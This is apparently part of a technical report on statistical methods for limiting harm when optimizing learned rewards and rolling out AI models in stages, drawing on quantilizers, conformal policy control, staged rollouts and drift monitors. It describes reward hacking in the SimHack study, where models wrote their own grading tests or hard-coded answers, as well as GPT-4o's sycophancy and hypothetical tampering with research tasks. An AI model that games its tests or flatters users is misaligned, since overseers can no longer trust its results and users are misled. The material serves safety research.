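For best-of-n, the cost of predicting one level from another has a simple formula, which follows from the definition of best-of-n and is not a published result. Let u be the share of base-policy answers to the same prompt that score below a given answer. If scores are continuous, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for the base policy. Under best-of-n its density is n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. The weight for predicting level n₂ from level n₁ is therefore

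w = (n₂/n₁) × u^(n₂−n₁).

Its average is 1. Averaging its square over the answers at level n₁ gives

V = ∫₀¹ w² × n₁u^(n₁−1) du = n₂² / [n₁(2n₂ − n₁)].

If true reward varies about equally at all scores, m reweighted answers are about as informative as m/V fresh ones. Predicting n = 256 from the base policy gives V = 128, so an audit of 1,240 answers is about as informative as ten fresh answers. Predicting it from n = 64 gives V = 2.3, so the same audit is about as informative as 540 fresh answers.

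With r = n₂/n₁, the formula becomes V = r²/(2r − 1). This doesn't depend on the starting level because every fourfold step is the same operation. For example, the best of 256 answers is the best of four best-of-64 answers. V therefore stays the same from step to step when the levels are spaced by a constant ratio.

| Ratio between levels | Steps from n = 1 to n = 256 | V for each step | Sum of V over all steps |
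|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.3 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| 16 | 2 | 8.3 | 16.5 |
| 256 | 1 | 128 | 128 |

The last column is proportional to the total number of judgements needed to predict every level with the same precision. That total is smallest at a ratio of about 3.5, so the fourfold steps in the five-level example need close to the minimum number.

Like the standard KL formula, V is too pessimistic when there are only a few distinct answers. In the two-answer example from Beirami and colleagues, it never exceeds 2, however large n is.

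Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove a more general result that also applies to reinforcement learning. Reliable reweighting takes roughly e^KL samples, where KL is the divergence of the new distribution from the one that produced the data. This holds when the logarithm of the weight stays fairly close to its average. Quadrupling n in best-of-n always gives a divergence of 0.64 nats, so reweighting needs few answers. A policy 10 nats from the audited one would need about 22,000 answers, and one 20 nats away would need about 485 million.

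*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that such results can also be used to choose a closer target instead of collecting more data. If a developer has 1,000 judgements and wants them to be worth at least 400 fresh ones, V can be at most 2.5, and n can grow by a factor of about 4.4.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging the precision of a reweighted estimate from its sample variance, which can look small just because the samples with the largest weights haven't been drawn yet.

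Even a good prediction can't replace an audit near the peak. If true reward has a standard deviation of 1, 1,240 judged answers at n = 64 predict the change at n = 256 with a standard error of about 0.03. That is precise enough to detect a sudden loss of 0.2 but not the true gain of 0.0075. For best-of-n, the developer can generate the n = 256 answers privately, so the main benefit of reweighting is that it reuses judgements already collected.

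### Capping the likelihood ratio

A developer can limit harm at the next level without estimating anything there. Suppose the next policy gives no answer more than c times as often as the current one. If h(y) is the harm done by answer y, and is never negative, then

Σ π_next(y) h(y) ≤ c × Σ π_now(y) h(y),

so expected harm is at most c times its current level.

Best-of-n has such a cap. A harmful answer can be selected only if it is among the n draws, so the harm rate is at most n times the base policy's. This bound can be almost exact. For the trick described earlier, which appears in one in 10,000 base-policy answers, the bound at n = 256 is 2.56% and the actual rate is 2.53%.

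By the same reasoning, a fourfold step at most quadruples the harm rate. A developer whose ceiling on the harm rate is 1% can therefore approve n = 256 before trying it, by showing that the rate at n = 64 is below 0.25%. With an error probability of 0.025, this takes 1,474 answers with no harm, compared with 368 for a direct test at n = 256. Approving the new level without trying it therefore requires about four times as many judgements.

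Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), builds on the same bound. It ranks the base policy's actions by learned reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the base policy takes them. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. Choosing from the top 10% therefore causes at most ten times as much expected harm as following the base policy (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

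For a given cap, no strategy achieves a higher learned reward than a quantilizer. With a cap of 256, a quantilizer's answer outscores 99.8% of base-policy answers on average, compared with 99.6% for best-of-256. Best-of-256 takes 256 draws, and the quantilizer takes the same number on average if it keeps drawing until an answer passes the cutoff.

A KL budget offers no comparable protection. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed reward error, the policy was only 0.02 nats from the base policy but gave some answers a billion times as often.

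The bound has gaps. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's theorems and notes that they don't limit the harm from actions the base policy never takes. The result that quantilizers give the best guarantee assumes that true reward can fall far below the learned reward but can't exceed it by more than a fixed amount. Without that upper limit, imitating the base policy is the only approach with any guarantee.

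Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, the designer wanted a robot to hop forwards but rewarded it for leaning forwards, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations beat the reinforcement learners in all three tasks. But only the top 1% setting in the hopping task clearly beat plain imitation, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. They avoided the worst results of optimization, but these experiments give little evidence that they gained much from it.

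### Letting the data choose the cap

Conformal policy control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, chooses the cap from audited data. The developer starts with a policy π₀ whose average harm is known to be below a tolerance α, and an optimized policy π that nobody has tried. For a cap b, the method defines an intermediate policy

π_b(y|x) ∝ min(π(y|x), b × π₀(y|x)).

With a very small b this is the safe policy, and with a very large b it is the optimized one.

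The developer then works up through a list of caps, starting from the safest. At each cap, they reweight the audited answers to estimate the harm under π_b. They also add one imaginary answer with the largest possible weight and the worst possible harm, to represent the next real answer. If the weighted average is at most α, they go on to the next cap. At the first failure they stop and use the last cap that passed, much as in fixed-sequence testing. Picking the most aggressive cap that looks safe would favour caps whose estimated harm happens to be too low.

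The imaginary answer makes the method more conservative when data are scarce. Suppose the average weight is 1 and the largest possible weight is 10. With 1,000 audited answers, the imaginary answer gets 10/1,010 of the total weight and adds about 1 percentage point to the estimated harm. With 100 audited answers, it adds 9.1 points, which uses up nearly all of a 10% tolerance before any observed harm is counted.

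To produce an answer from π_b, the developer can use rejection sampling. They draw an answer from π and keep it with probability

min(1, b × π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)),

and otherwise draw again. An answer that π gives 50 times as often as π₀ survives a fifth of the time if b is 10. When the cap is small, it is more efficient to draw from π₀ and adjust the acceptance probability accordingly. No retraining is needed, so the developer can change the tolerance later.

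If harm ranges from 0 to B, Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected harm ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

Here ε measures the relative change in the chosen cap when one data point replaces another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.145, so an unstable choice of cap can add noticeably to the stated tolerance. The proof also assumes exact weights, which the practical version only approximates. The guarantee covers only a change of policy. If users start asking different questions, the old data no longer represent them.

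The method worked in the team's experiments. In one, a small language model proposed sequences of symbols for a synthetic problem modelled on protein design. The share of unusable sequences quickly rose above 80% without control, but stayed near the chosen tolerance with it. At tolerances above 60%, the sequences were even slightly better than without control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In another experiment, a model chose which data to learn from on three prediction tasks. The method kept violations at the 20% tolerance while prediction error fell. These tolerances are much looser than anyone would accept for dangerous advice, so the experiments provide little evidence about rare harms.

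### Stopping at a known angle

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that needs no audits during training. The rule relies on knowing in advance a bound on how far the learned reward can differ from the true one.

We can describe a policy by listing how often it takes each action in each situation. Its expected reward is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the corresponding reward. The policy is then a point in a space, and the learned and true rewards are two directions in that space. The angle θ between these directions measures how much the two rewards disagree, and at 0° they rank all policies identically.

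Suppose a training step moves the policy in a direction at angle φ to the learned reward. True reward lies within θ of the learned reward, so in the worst case the step is at angle φ + θ to true reward. True reward can fall only if that angle exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The learned reward gained per unit of movement is proportional to cos φ, so the rule is to stop when

gain in learned reward / distance moved < sin θ × (length of the learned reward vector).

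Training stops when the learned reward rises at less than half its maximum possible rate if θ = 30°, or at less than 87% of that maximum if θ = 60°. The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, so the theorem gives the correct rule to implement.

The team tested the rule in small simulated worlds such as grids and trees. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 results. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle could fall, even though most would keep rising, so it eliminates false advances but causes many false holds.

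If the true angle is larger than the assumed one, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements. For a language model, this has the same weakness as validating the reward model once at the start, because judgements of the current policy's usual outputs could miss the errors that further optimization will expose.

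### Forecasting when hacking takes over

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts when reward hacking will become dominant in a training run that hasn't started. The study used Qwen3 models learning to solve programming problems with known loopholes. In one setting, a model could write the test function that graded its code. In the other, it could hard-code the answers to tests shown in the prompt. The reward came from a program rather than a learned reward model, but training raised the score at the expense of true quality in the same way.

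The team defined onset as the first training step when at least half of the answers are hacks. A model's hacking rate before training didn't determine its onset, and models that began with more hacking sometimes took longer to reach it. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem all affected onset.

For each problem, SimHack tracks the probabilities that an answer is correct, a hack or something else, without simulating the neural network. At every simulated step, it draws answers from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using effects estimated from earlier real runs. Rewarding a hack on one problem can increase hacking on others. Repeating the simulation many times gives a distribution of hacking onset times.

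After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the team predicted onset for eight training recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The error in the median onset was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for a prediction from five real runs of the same recipe. The prediction from five runs was less accurate partly because repeated runs vary so much.

A developer who wants to stop before hacking takes over needs to know how early that might happen. SimHack's advantage over the five real runs nearly disappears here, with a prediction loss of 0.079 against their 0.083 for the 20th percentile of onset times. SimHack is still useful because it needs no training run of the target recipe. But the predicted onset can't serve as a stopping point, because half the answers are already hacks by then, which is far past any sensible harm ceiling.

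The forecasts are better suited to choosing between recipes. SimHack ranked the eight recipes well, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual order. In real runs, four orderings of the training problems chosen using SimHack delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before that point. Starting with the easy problems, a common practice, tended to make hacking start earlier.

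SimHack needs earlier runs on the same set of problems and a detector that recognizes the hack. It can't forecast a kind of hacking that the detector misses.

### What dose-escalation trials do

Researchers testing a new cancer drug on people for the first time face the same problem. They can't learn how toxic a dose is until somebody takes it, so they start low and raise the dose in steps.

The traditional method is the 3+3 rule. Three patients receive a dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the researchers escalate only if none of them has a severe side effect. Otherwise escalation stops. If each patient has a severe side effect with probability p, the chance of escalating is

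(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

| True rate of severe side effects | Chance of escalating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

At a true rate of 30%, the first term is 0.343 and the second is 0.151, which sum to 0.494. If 30% is unacceptable, the rule makes a false advance about half the time, roughly 20 times the usual 2.5%. To reach 2.5%, researchers would need to see no severe side effects in 11 patients. A dose with a true rate of 10% would pass that test only 31% of the time.

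The 3+3 rule limits the number of people harmed at each dose rather than the probability of a wrong decision. If the true rate of severe side effects at a dose is 30%, the rule treats an average of 4.3 patients at that dose, and 1.3 of them have severe side effects. This trade-off makes sense when every observation may injure someone, but a developer whose judges read saved answers doesn't have that reason to accept a 49% error rate.

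The continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher introduced in 1990, uses the data from all doses together. Researchers assume a curve relating dose to toxicity, update it after each patient or small group, and give the next patient the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to a target. Escalation with overdose control, which Babb, Rogatko and Zacks introduced in 1998, adds a limit, often 25%, on the probability that the chosen dose is too toxic.

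The two methods can disagree. Suppose the target is 30%, and the data imply a 60% chance that the next dose has a toxicity of 10% and a 40% chance that it has a toxicity of 50%. The average toxicity is 26%, close enough to the target for the reassessment method to allow the dose. Overdose control rejects it because there is a 40% chance that it is too toxic.

A developer could treat each level of optimization pressure on a learned reward as a dose and a specified harm as the side effect. Overdose control would suit an agent whose test runs have real consequences. But both methods assume that toxicity rises along a fairly smooth curve, so an abrupt jump caused by a new exploit would make their predictions wrong. Quadrupling the dose of a harmless drug could make it lethal, but quadrupling n in best-of-n can at most quadruple the harm rate.

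### Behaviour that hasn't appeared yet

Reweighting can change how much an observed answer counts, but it can't add an answer that nobody observed. If the current policy shows some behaviour with probability q, an audit of m answers has probability (1 − q)^m of containing no example of it. As Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) note in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, the estimate is exactly zero when the audit contains no example, so m must be many times larger than 1/q for the estimate to be reliable.

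If the current policy shows the behaviour once in a million answers, an audit of 1,240 answers will miss it 99.9% of the time. A reinforcement-learning update could still raise the rate to 5%. After such a miss, the reweighted estimate for the updated policy would be zero, with an estimated standard error of zero, so there would be no sign of a problem.

Raising n fourfold in best-of-n can't produce this surprise, because it can at most quadruple a behaviour's rate. A behaviour that makes up 5% of answers at n = 256 must make up at least 1.25% at n = 64, where an audit of 1,240 answers has only about a 2 in 10 million chance of missing it. If the audit finds no example, the developer can conclude with 97.5% confidence that the rate is below 0.3% at n = 64, and so below 1.2% at n = 256.

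This reasoning requires that the judges recognize the behaviour and that the likelihood ratio be capped. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't cap it. The developer can impose a cap by rejection sampling, as in conformal policy control, or instead run the new policy in an isolated test environment, where a behaviour that appears for the first time can't do damage.

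## Widening a deployment in stages

Audits of saved answers cover only the requests that the developer thought to include. Real users make other requests, so developers often release a model to a small share of users first and widen access in steps. The model stays the same throughout, so a single null hypothesis, such as "the new model does no worse than the old one", applies at every stage. Evidence from the first 1% of users therefore still counts when the model reaches 20%, whereas evidence from audits at different levels of optimization pressure can't be pooled.

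The drawback is that every observation exposes real people to possible harm. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, had already reached users when the company withdrew it.

### Uber's staged rollout

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes in detail the ride-hailing company Uber's procedure for releasing changes to its app. In an example with five one-day stages, the new feature reaches 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100% of users. Each stage before the last has a control group of equal size.

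The equal group sizes matter because conditions change between stages. Suppose 80% of sessions succeed on Friday and 60% on Saturday, with or without the feature. If the control group is 50% of users on both days while the treated group grows from 1% to 50%, nearly all the treated sessions happen on Saturday. The pooled success rates are then about 60% for the treated group and 70% for the control group.

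The system compares the groups with a mixture sequential probability ratio test. Wald's test sets the null hypothesis against one specific alternative. The mixture version averages the likelihood ratio over a normal distribution of possible differences, much as a gambler might split their wealth among several bets. If D is the observed difference and V its variance, the test gives the interval

D ± √{[V(V + τ)/τ] × [2 ln(1/α) + ln((V + τ)/V)]},

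where τ is the variance of the assumed differences. The system raises an alarm when the interval excludes zero. At α = 0.05 the interval extends at least 3.0 standard errors each way, compared with 1.96 for a test with a single look. By the paper's approximation, 90% power takes about 1.6 times as many observations as a fixed-size test.

The test assumes independent observations, but one person's sessions tend to resemble each other. If everyone has ten sessions and any two by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the true variance of the average is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what the test assumes. Zhao and colleagues correct for this with a jackknife. They randomly divide the users into R groups, recompute the average with each group left out in turn, and estimate

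variance of the average = [(R − 1)/R] × Σ (average without group r − overall average)².

All of a person's sessions fall in the same group, so any correlation between them increases the spread of these averages. On a week of real data with no true difference between groups, checked every hour, the uncorrected test gave too many false positives, while the corrected test kept the false positive rate below 5%. The same correction would suit a chatbot, where one user may send hundreds of related requests.

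### When to expose more users

A monitor that has raised no alarm may simply have too little data, so the framework needs a separate rule for widening access. Zhao and colleagues compare three such rules.

The time-based rule moves to the next stage after a fixed period without an alarm. The power-based rule exposes enough users for the test to detect a chosen change, such as 2%, with a chosen power. If the observed difference is already larger than that change, the rule exposes fewer users, because a larger difference takes less data to confirm.

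The risk-based rule limits the total damage. The developer chooses a tolerable loss C and an acceptable probability of exceeding it, such as 10%. If the data so far suggest an average change of m per user, with a standard deviation of s for the remaining uncertainty, the total number of exposed users may be at most

N = C / (1.28s − m).

Suppose C is 100 lost orders, m is zero and s is 0.01. The limit is then about 7,800 users, and it doubles if more data halve s. If m is −0.01 instead, the limit falls to about 4,400. If m is above 1.28s, any number of users is acceptable, but the printed formulas incorrectly return zero additional users. The printed formula for the next stage's share also swaps a minimum and a maximum, so it would expose at least half of all users immediately.

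The team tested the rules on real data from a harmless feature, with 200 runs per setting. In half of the settings, they added an artificial change averaging 5% to simulate harm.

| Ramp-up rule | Average hours to detect the harm | Average hours to release a harmless feature fully | Harmful runs that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based, second stage at 5% | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Time-based, second stage at 10% | 52 | 63 | 22% |
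| Power-based | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 12% |

The risk-based rule was the fastest in both directions and came close to its 10% target. With only 200 runs, the gap between 12% and 14% could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 12% and 22% probably isn't. The slower time-based rule kept losses just as low, so the main advantage of the risk-based rule here is speed.

The 5% error rate in this framework limits false alarms, which delay harmless features and correspond to false holds when deciding how much optimization pressure to apply. The false-advance rate depends on the test's power. It was between 1% and 3% for a change of about 5%, and would be higher for a smaller change. A developer who wants to limit false advances can instead use the same interval for a margin test.

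### Harms too rare to average

Average metrics say little about a harm that affects one use in a million. Let p be the probability of harm in each use. If uses are independent, the chance of N uses without harm is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN). This falls to 5% when pN = ln 20, which is about 3, so after N harmless uses the 95% upper limit on p is about

3/N.

After N uses without harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm per use is 3/N with a 5% error, or 3.7/N with the 2.5% error used for the earlier audits. As long as no harm has occurred, the developer can check the 3/N limit as often as they like, because it can be wrong only if the first 3/p uses were all harmless, where p is the true rate of harm. The chance of that is 5%.

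The next table shows what three stages can establish, assuming independent uses and perfect detection.

| Uses so far | Highest rate still plausible after no harm | Chance of seeing a harm with a rate of 1 in 10,000 | Chance of seeing a harm with a rate of 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | almost 100% | 10% |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | almost 100% | almost 100% |

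Passing even the last stage does not rule out a large number of harms. At a rate of 1 in 3.3 million, a service used 10 billion times a year would cause about 3,000 harms in that year.

The larger the step, the more harm the next stage could cause. If the next stage has r times as many uses as all those so far, a clean record can't rule out a rate that would cause 3r harms in that stage on average. For the hundredfold steps in the table, that is about 300. If the next stage only doubles the total number of uses, r is 1 and the figure falls to three. If even one occurrence would be intolerable, a clean record at a smaller scale can't justify any large expansion, and the developer needs other evidence, such as tests in an isolated environment.

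The data are still useful after one harmful event, which raises the limit from 3/N to 4.7/N if the developer fixed N in advance. Missed events are a bigger problem, because if users report only a tenth of harms, a record with no reports gives a limit of 30/N.

### Slow and correlated harms

Some harms take time to appear. A chatbot's bad financial advice may not cost its user money until months later. Suppose the total number of uses doubles every week and a harm takes four weeks to appear. Only a sixteenth of the uses are then old enough to reveal it, so the limit is 48/N instead of 3/N. Pausing the expansion for four weeks would fix this, which is a good reason to make the waiting period as long as the delay.

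Uses may also fail together. Suppose 20,000 companies each make 500 requests, for a total of 10 million, and whether a request causes harm depends entirely on how the company has set up the model. The developer then has 20,000 independent observations, and the limit is 1 in 6,700. Treating every request as independent would make the limit 500 times lower.

Timing can also be the shared cause of failures. A method for bypassing a model's safeguards may cause no harm for months and then spread to thousands of people in a day. A two-month rollout with no election can't reveal a fault that appears only during elections, however many users take part.

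Finally, wider exposure can change the rate of harm. A trading assistant used by 1% of investors may not affect prices, whereas one used by half of them could cause a crash. The hypothesis tested at 1% then differs from the one that matters at 50%, so widening the deployment of a fixed model loses its main statistical advantage.

### Success metrics and guardrails

Large online services run staged tests constantly. Spotify runs over 10,000 experiments a year, according to its article *What is Alpha Spending?*. It tests whether the new version is better on success metrics, which measure what the change is meant to improve, and whether it is worse on guardrail metrics, which measure something that should not get worse, such as how often the app crashes. Each kind of metric has its own spending function and boundaries.

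At this scale, false alarms are a serious problem. If none of 10,000 changes did harm, a guardrail test with a 5% false positive rate would still raise about 500 alarms. If a guardrail like Uber's monitor raises no alarm, that is reassuring only to the extent that the test had the power to detect harm.

Companies choose different tests partly because their data arrive differently. Spotify uses group sequential tests because its data come in daily batches and it can usually estimate the maximum sample size. It names Optimizely, Uber, Netflix and Amplitude among the companies that have used or extended the mixture test, which is always valid and needs no maximum sample size. In Spotify's simulation of a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, with 14 looks and 500 people in each group, the group sequential test had a power of 90% to 93%, compared with 67% to 72% for the always-valid tests. If the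 experimenters expected 750 people per group but got only 500, the group sequential test's power fell to between 72% and 83%, depending on the spending function.

Spotify prefers O'Brien–Fleming-type spending because most of its experiments run close to their planned length, but it would be a poor choice for detecting harm in a rollout whose stages grow rapidly. With equally long stages at 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of users, the first stage supplies only 1.3% of the data collected before full release. At a one-sided error rate of 0.025, an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary then requires a standardized difference of about 19.5 to raise an alarm, which is unreachable in practice, while a Pocock-type boundary requires about 3.3.

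### Watching for a later change

Once everyone has the new model, there is no control group unless the developer keeps some users on the old one. The purpose also changes from testing whether the model is harmful now, during the rollout, to detecting after release that a model which worked well for months has become worse, perhaps because its users or the tools it relies on have changed.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, ignore changes that do little damage. The developer chooses a loss between fixed limits, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and a tolerance. The null hypothesis is that average loss in use exceeds average loss before release by no more than the tolerance. The method computes an upper confidence limit for the earlier loss from a fixed sample, then updates a lower limit for the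 current loss after each labelled case, using a confidence sequence. It raises an alarm when

lower limit now > upper limit before + tolerance.

If each limit has an error probability of 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds even if the types of request keep changing, provided cases are independent. But the method needs the true outcome for at least some cases, and a learned reward can't replace that outcome.

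When conditions change, the test tracks the average loss since release, so a long good record delays detection of a recent decline, much as early improvement delays the betting alarm during training. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are wrong for the first 100,000 uses and 15% afterwards, and the tolerance is an increase of 2 percentage points. Even without noise, the average since release passes 7% only after another 25,000 uses. If the decline starts after a million uses, it takes another 250,000 uses.

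Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard remedy of starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm when any test does. But if new tests keep starting indefinitely, one will eventually raise a false alarm, so the developer has to give up the lifetime limit and balance the average time between false alarms against the average delay in detecting a real change.

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that if each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/δ observations. A δ of 5% guarantees an average wait of only 20 observations, so the developer needs a much smaller value. In the next table, judges compare the deployed model's answers with saved answers from an earlier version. The saved answers win half the time before the change and 60% of the time after it. The delays come from the growth formula for betting tests, and the last column assumes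 100 decisive pairs a day.

| δ for each test | Minimum average wait for a false alarm | Approximate delay after a real change | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 pairs (10 days) | 340 pairs | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 pairs (100 days) | 460 pairs | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million pairs (27 years) | 690 pairs | 6.9 |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay. Larger harms are quicker to detect, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method. If the saved answers win 70% of the time after the change, and the bets are tuned to that rate, the delay in the middle row falls from 460 pairs to about 110.

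In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) also try to find out why a model has become worse. Their example is a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An influx of younger patients may be harmless, because the system's data includes many of them and their risk is easy to predict. Much older patients may be unlike anyone in the data. A new microbe that is especially dangerous for children would change the relationship between age and risk.

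WATCH scores each new patient by how unusual the case is, for example by the size of the prediction error, and ranks that score among the scores of earlier patients. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a gambler who bets on unusual ranks can't expect to profit. The standard version of this test raises an alarm about any change, even a harmless one. When the mix of patients shifts mildly, WATCH reweights the earlier patients to match the new mix, so the gambler profits only from changes that reweighting can't account for. A second gambler bets on the patients' characteristics alone. If only the first gambler profits, the relationship between characteristics and outcomes has probably changed.

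The usual limit on false alarms in betting tests applies here only if the weights are right. A later version of the paper added a key assumption.

Developers also keep changing the systems they monitor. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) points out that monitors like Podkopaev and Ramdas's are valid for only one fixed model. It presents an alarm for language models that look up documents before answering. The alarm tests whether every version in use stays within its permitted error rate. The operator can change the system at any time, subject to conditions that an auditor can check afterwards.

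These methods are not yet standard practice for AI releases. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which deals with decision systems whose true outcomes arrive late, says that anytime-valid methods have not been used to judge whether the evidence for governance decisions is sufficient. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that deployed models need alarms that remain valid when observations depend on each other, and that each alarm should lead to an audit or human review.

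### What AI developers publish about staging

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published several commitments and proposals to slow the development or use of new models. These measures resemble staged deployment, but they concern kinds of work and levels of capability more than the share of users with access.

The most specific commitment comes from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to help prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. Amodei calls it an experiment, and proposes that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend.

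The commitment works like Uber's time-based rule without the monitor. It specifies when the wait ends, but doesn't specify a hypothesis to test in the meantime or a result that would prolong the wait. Still, a fixed wait is simple and easy for outsiders to understand, and nobody can shorten it by choosing a convenient metric. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with the time-based rule because it is transparent and easy to implement.

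Critics have mostly objected to the length of the waits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that they would add only 84 days of delay over six generations of models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more positive. His group's model predicts that 14-day waits would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and 60-to-90-day waits by about two months. Both objections concern the time a wait adds rather than the evidence it produces, which depends on what the company measures in the meantime.

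Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development. The stated purpose doesn't include a level of safety at which the pause would end.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something closer to a rule for when to advance (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would agree on a limit, not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone", and then set the next one. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

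Davidmanheim objects that perplexity per token (the unit of text a model processes) isn't comparable between companies. If two models assign the same probability to a passage but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, a log-perplexity of 0.70 per token for the first corresponds to 0.54 for the second. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the underlying measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. A limit based on it alone would therefore not restrict how hard a developer optimizes a learned reward.

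| Practice | Hypothesis | Error rate | Rule for advancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's staged rollout | The feature doesn't change the metric | 5% for false alarms | No alarm, plus a rule based on time, power or risk |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | None stated | None stated | 14 days pass |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | None stated | None stated | 60 to 90 days pass, unless an agency extends the wait |
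| Anthropic's release pause | None stated | None stated | Safety and security measures keep up |
| OpenAI's proposed common limits | None stated | None stated | Developers reach an agreed milestone in monitoring |

A developer could add a null hypothesis and an error rate to a waiting period. For instance, the null hypothesis could be that a new model tampers with at least 1 in 10,000 of the research tasks it receives. With an error rate of 5%, the model would have to complete about 30,000 independent tasks without tampering before it could work on its successors. That is roughly 2,100 tasks a day for 14 days, or 4,300 a day if the monitors catch only half of all tampering. Tasks that share code or instructions may not be independent, so the developer would need to spread them over many projects or wait longer.

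## When passing the test does not show that the reward is sound

An error rate of 2.5% limits how often chance alone produces a pass. It applies to the narrow claim that a measured outcome meets a condition on data that had no influence on the model under test. Developers usually want to know more broadly whether the learned reward is still a good guide to quality. A correct calculation can support the narrow claim even when the reward is no longer a good guide.

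### An audit of the wrong outcome

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

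The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the release evaluations measured it. OpenAI had to weigh the favourable results against the testers' unease, and it launched the model. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

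A stricter error rate would not have stopped the release. OpenAI did not publish its numbers, so suppose for illustration that users prefer the new model's answers 55% of the time and the company collects 10,000 comparisons. The standardized difference would be about 10, above the thresholds of 1.96 for an error rate of 0.025 and 4.75 for one in a million. The model would pass either test almost every time because users do prefer its answers. Collecting more data would make the company more certain of that preference, but user preference would still be the wrong measure.

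User ratings were also part of both the new reward and the metrics OpenAI used in its comparison tests, and an audit can't reveal an error that it shares with the reward.

Sycophancy can be measured separately. Wang and colleagues asked models 300 factual questions in four forms, including one in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Their learned rewards scored answers that followed the wrong suggestion about as highly as answers that didn't, although the true reward for following it was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Sycophancy did not grow during their training runs, but they conjecture that it would if the reward favored agreement. Thumbs-up ratings may favor agreement.

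OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the comparison tests look good. In effect, these changes add harm ceilings and a right to decline after a pass. Testers' impressions are enough to justify declining, because declining can't cause a false advance. The ceilings are more limited because each covers only a harm that somebody has thought to measure.

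### Using the same prompts again

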